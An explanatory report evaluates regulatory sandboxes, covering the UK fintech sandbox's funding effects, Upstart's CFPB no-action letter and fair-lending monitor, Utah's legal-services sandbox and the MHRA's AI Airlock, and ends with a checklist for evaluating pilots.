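The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, some of which also cover other technologies, but finds that products often struggle to move from a sandbox into ordinary use. Most of the EU's sandboxes have been delayed, and there are few results to judge yet.

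### Funding in the UK financial sandbox

The best-known evidence on benefits to companies comes from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised 15% more capital after they entered. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, which would turn a 10% chance in a given period into 15%. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

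*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), an earlier version of the study, uses data on capital raised by UK fintech companies between 2014 and 2019. The sample includes companies that joined the sandbox and a large group of comparable ones that did not. Companies entered at different times, which helps separate the effect of the sandbox from that of a good year for the whole industry. If one company entered in 2016 and a similar one in 2018, the second company's funding in 2017 gives some idea of how much the first would have raised that year without the sandbox.

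This method can't rule out every other explanation. A company may apply when its product is nearly ready, which is also when investors become interested. Officials may also pick companies that would have done well anyway.

The pattern of results suggests that the sandbox itself helped. Smaller and younger companies, which investors find harder to assess, gained the most. After entering the sandbox, companies attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad. Companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, perhaps because they needed the regulator's guidance less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox probably reduced both investors' uncertainty and the cost of dealing with regulation.

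These findings are weak evidence about safety. Investors put money into a company because they expect a profit, and a lender that hides its fees may be more profitable than an honest one until somebody notices. If the sandbox had increased funding by 15% for safe and dangerous products alike, the study would have found the same effect. Survival is also a weak measure of safety, because a company can stay in business while its customers lose money.

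In its 2017 review of the sandbox, the regulator reported that about 90% of the companies in the first group that finished testing went on towards a wider launch. That could mean that the regulator chose good products and helped improve them, or that the tests rarely stopped a bad one.

In a later study of the wider industry, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found evidence of positive externalities, meaning benefits to people or companies not taking part. This strengthens the economic case for the sandbox but is not evidence about customers' losses. Researchers could measure those losses by comparing upheld complaints and refunds per 10,000 customers at sandbox companies and at similar companies outside, during the tests and for several years afterward.

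### Upstart's no-action letter

The American lending company Upstart had to produce evidence about users as a condition of its relief. Its AI model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, and banks use it to approve and price loans. Besides credit history, the model uses data such as education and employment. This raised a question under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, because where people studied can be related to their race.

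In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart its first no-action letter. CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over the model described in its application. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its applicants, its lending decisions and its effect on access to credit.

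Upstart also had to compare its model with a conventional one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. The bureau published the main results in 2019, in CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*:

| Applicants | Increase in approvals over the conventional model |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 27% |
| Each race, ethnicity and sex group tested | 23–29% |
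| Credit scores from 620 to 660 | About 100% |
| Under 25 | 32% |
| Income under $50,000 | 13% |

The average annual interest rate on approved loans, including fees, was 16% lower, equivalent to a drop from 25% to 21%. The rate was 15–17% lower for each race, ethnicity and sex group.

Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the bureau did not repeat it. A clear strength of the design was that both models assessed Upstart's own applicants, so differences between customers could not explain the result. But the conventional model was hypothetical, and Upstart would look better against a weak one than against the best one a bank might use. Someone other than Upstart should therefore have chosen the conventional model.

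The published results also left out how many of the extra borrowers repaid. Suppose a model approves 1,000 people whom a conventional lender would have refused. If 900 repay and each gains $300 from the loan, they gain $270,000 in total. If the other 100 default and each loses $3,000 in fees and damaged credit, they lose $300,000 in total. Approvals have gone up, but these borrowers are $30,000 worse off as a group.

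### The outside monitor

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended certain colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but that December it made an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. The bureau had renewed Upstart's no-action letter the month before, but the monitoring came from this separate agreement.

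Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), which covers more than three years of monitoring, reports no quantitative evidence that individual variables acted as close stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age, though the monitor's method could not rule this out. But the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, and the gap was large enough to matter. Such a gap is not in itself illegal, and the monitor noted that it often finds one in other lenders' models.

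This is consistent with the 2019 results, in which every group gained, because approval rates can rise for every group without the disparity between them shrinking. Suppose a conventional model approves 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. If a new model raises both rates by a quarter, to 50% and 37.5%, the Black approval rate is still only 75% of the white rate. The monitor looked for a fairer model whenever a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's.

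The monitor found a replacement model that would probably have been workable and would have reduced the gap for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor could not recommend that replacement. It instead recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to future updates.

The monitor and Upstart then disagreed about how accurate a fairer model has to be. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, but because of random variation its true score could be anywhere from 79 to 81. A fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept it because 79.5 falls within that range. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly. If both models assess the same borrowers, the difference might be 0.5 with an uncertainty of only 0.2, which would make the fairer model almost certainly less accurate.

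Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference exists, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference was big enough to matter to the business. In the monitor's tests, which measured only how well the models predicted defaults, a fairer model was almost as good as the existing one. Upstart replied that its lenders and investors were highly sensitive to accuracy in predicting both defaults and early repayment. The monitor worried that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if it must match the existing one exactly.

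Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It also gave outside testers unusually broad access to its model and data, which is why so much is known about the disagreement.

### Why Upstart gave up its letter

The 2020 letter required Upstart to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to its model. On 13 April 2022, the company gave notice that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB said it needed time to review them, so Upstart asked it to end the letter. The bureau did so on 8 June, eight weeks after the notice. By then Upstart was operating on a large scale, as its partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021.

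Manas (2022), in *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*, reported that Upstart wanted to keep its risk models accurate and also cited changing priorities at the bureau. Accuracy was a fair reason to end the letter, because a credit model trained in good times may misjudge borrowers when prices or interest rates rise. Upstart promised to keep testing every update for fairness before using it. But it could now change its model without the bureau's review, and the bureau lost its special arrangement for studying the model.

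### Evaluating a model that keeps changing

An evaluation of an AI system can be out of date before it is finished. The monitor's second and third reports on Upstart came out ten months apart. If a company updates its model every three months and each evaluation takes ten, the evaluator will always describe a model no longer in use.

One remedy is for the company to keep a working copy of each version, together with the data needed to test it. An evaluator can then finish analyzing the old version and check whether a fault found there also exists in the new one. When it is safe, the company can also leave a small random share of users on the old version for a time. If the new version approves a larger share of loan applications than the old one in the same month, a change in the economy is unlikely to be the reason.

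The agency can also agree in advance on how the company may update its model. For example, a lender might be allowed to retrain its model on recent loans as long as accuracy and every group's relative approval rate stay above stated levels. Adding a new kind of personal data would still need approval, but the agency would have to decide within, say, 30 days.

### The bureau's policy since Upstart

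In January 2025 the CFPB adopted new terms in its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025). It objected that outsiders had apparently taken Upstart's letter as an endorsement, and that Upstart had become a market leader after receiving relief its competitors lacked. This does not prove that the letter caused Upstart's success, but the bureau had a good reason to avoid favouring one company.

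Under the new policy, the bureau would not give relief on a topic to only one company and would invite competitors to apply. It would publish applications for 60 days of comment and ban recipients from advertising their letters, and each letter would expire after two years. Applicants would have to show that their product filled an unmet need, and promising wider access would not be enough. A letter would end automatically if the product changed and no longer matched the application, unless the bureau had approved the change.

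Automatic termination would prevent a company from getting an exemption for one product and then selling another. For AI, though, it could discourage useful updates unless the application described both the current model and how it would be updated.

The policy lasted four months. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists it among the documents the bureau withdrew that May. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The bureau can probably still issue individual letters, because its power to do so never depended on the policy. But the withdrawal removed the published terms for applicants.

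The law behind the dispute has also changed. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately hurts a protected group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the doctrine from the CFPB's regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement.

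The monitor's search for a fairer model relied on the doctrine of disparate impact, so the bureau has little reason to ask for such a search under the new rule. But the rule followed a wider move by the Trump administration against disparate impact, so an evaluator should not count it as a result of the Upstart pilot merely because it came later and concerned the same law.

### Harm in Utah's legal-services sandbox

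Utah's Supreme Court measured harm more directly in the legal-services sandbox it opened in 2020. Participants included firms not owned by lawyers and providers that used trained staff or software to give legal help. The court's innovation office sorted participants by risk and supervised the riskier ones more closely. For instance, it rated a law firm with outside investors as low risk and software that advised clients without a lawyer as high risk.

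The court defined consumer harm as a client getting an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buying an unnecessary or inappropriate legal service. This definition is useful because it describes what can happen to the client. Defining harm as breaking the old rules would have been circular, since the sandbox existed to test whether breaking them hurt anyone.

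Participants also had to report how many services they provided, so the office could calculate a complaint rate. They delivered tens of thousands of services in the first few years, with fewer than one harm-related complaint per thousand. This is good evidence that the services did not frequently cause harm that clients notice.

Legal mistakes are often hard to notice. A tenant who gets bad advice may never learn that she had a defence against eviction, and a mistake in a will may go unnoticed until the client dies. Suppose a programme delivers 50,000 services and receives ten complaints of harm, or one per 5,000 services. If only one in 50 harmed clients complains, the programme has harmed 500 clients, or one per 100 services.

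Independent lawyers could find more of these mistakes by checking a random sample of cases. They should also call some of the clients, because the file alone may not reveal an error.

The result also depends on what the service is compared with. A service that makes more mistakes than an experienced lawyer may still help people who would otherwise have had no lawyer, but it might leave clients who could have afforded one worse off. An evaluator therefore needs to know what each client would have done without the sandbox.

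The court planned a two-year pilot, then extended it to seven years, until August 2027. It later narrowed the programme, requiring participants to show that their services were innovative and would reach people in Utah who lacked legal help. Many earlier participants left. The new criteria mainly concerned benefit to users, which a low complaint rate could not establish. A company might have satisfied clients and still do little for access to justice if most of them could already hire a lawyer.

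### What the AI Airlock found

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out where its rules fit AI badly. For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, the agency received 51 applications and chose seven products, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Four of the seven took part only in simulations, in which experts worked through imagined cases.

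The most useful finding came from TORTUS, a system that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. One safeguard was meant to block attempts to manipulate the system into going beyond its permitted role. It worked well in a virtual test but had no significant effect in real use, because ordinary users made no such attempts. A second safeguard, which removed invented content from the notes, worked in both settings.

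About 39% of real notes contained signs of content beyond the product's intended purpose, such as material that came close to a diagnosis, when no safeguards were active, compared with 20% when they were. This drop is hard to reconcile with the finding that the first safeguard made no significant difference in real use, unless the two results cover different safeguards or measures. Even 20% is too high for a regulator to rely on the product's label to describe what it does.

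Experts at the workshops also expected clinicians to check an AI system less carefully as they come to trust it. Utah's prescribing pilot faces the same risk. The Airlock did not measure whether this happened, but the MHRA suggests monitoring signs of it, such as how long clinicians spend on a review and how much they edit.

Human experts can be an unreliable baseline for judging an AI system. Octopath, a system for examining tissue samples, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the detections were real. If the evaluator treats the pathologists as always right, each real cell that only the system found counts as a mistake by the system. A better baseline would use the staining, or a panel of experts who don't know which cells the system marked.

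The Airlock also examined how to manage updates. A new version of PANProfiler, which looks for signs of cancer in tissue images, was better than the previous one and had the same purpose, but current guidance did not make clear whether the update needed a new assessment. For many devices, the MHRA prefers a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. In a plan for software that summarises hospital discharge records, the measures used to monitor the live system would also determine whether an update could go ahead.

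While the MHRA was preparing its report, the government published draft regulations that would allow such plans, in which a manufacturer sets out future software changes in advance (Latham & Watkins, *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*). The draft covers only devices that an outside body must approve, so it would not help PANProfiler, which is in a lower category.

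The second phase did not change any rules. The MHRA says its report is not formal guidance, and most of the report's recommendations are for the agency to write some. The draft regulations are closer to a rule change, but regulators in several countries were already discussing such plans, so it is hard to tell how much the Airlock contributed.

The MHRA hired an outside research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the programme. Participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it, but they most consistently asked for clearer guidance and changes in policy. Some also thought that tests needed six to twelve months, though the whole engagement period had lasted six. Their satisfaction is good evidence that the MHRA ran helpful workshops, but it does not show whether patients are safer. The MHRA could begin to find that out in the third phase, which is funded for three years from April 2026.

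### An evaluation checklist

An agency should settle the following points before the first user joins and check them again when the pilot ends.

1. **Baseline.** What would the same people have had without the exemption? The agency should name the comparison in advance and have someone other than the company build it. For a legal service, the answer may be no help at all. For a medical system, it may be an expert who also makes mistakes.

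2. **Denominator.** How many people used the product, how many times, and how many did the evaluator follow up? If ten of 10,000 users report an injury, the rate looks like one in 1,000. If the evaluator reached only 2,000 users, the rate among those it knows about is one in 200. Utah's early prescribing results, which gave percentages without the number of cases, could not pass this test.

3. **Independent access to data.** Can the evaluator test each version of the system and see the underlying records, including those of people the system rejected? An analysis of Upstart's approved borrowers alone, for example, could not reveal whether it had wrongly refused others. The evaluator should keep this access if the company leaves early.

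4. **Follow-up after the pilot.** Will somebody still be looking when the harm appears? A three-year loan made in the last month of a pilot can go into default long after the final report. The agency should set the follow-up period by the time the harm takes to appear and require the company to pay for it in advance.

5. **A public decision on the rule.** By a fixed date, the agency should announce whether it will keep the rule, change it or ask the legislature to do so, and which results support that choice. It may decide that the evidence is too weak. In that case it should name the missing evidence and either commission a study that could supply it or let the exemption end.
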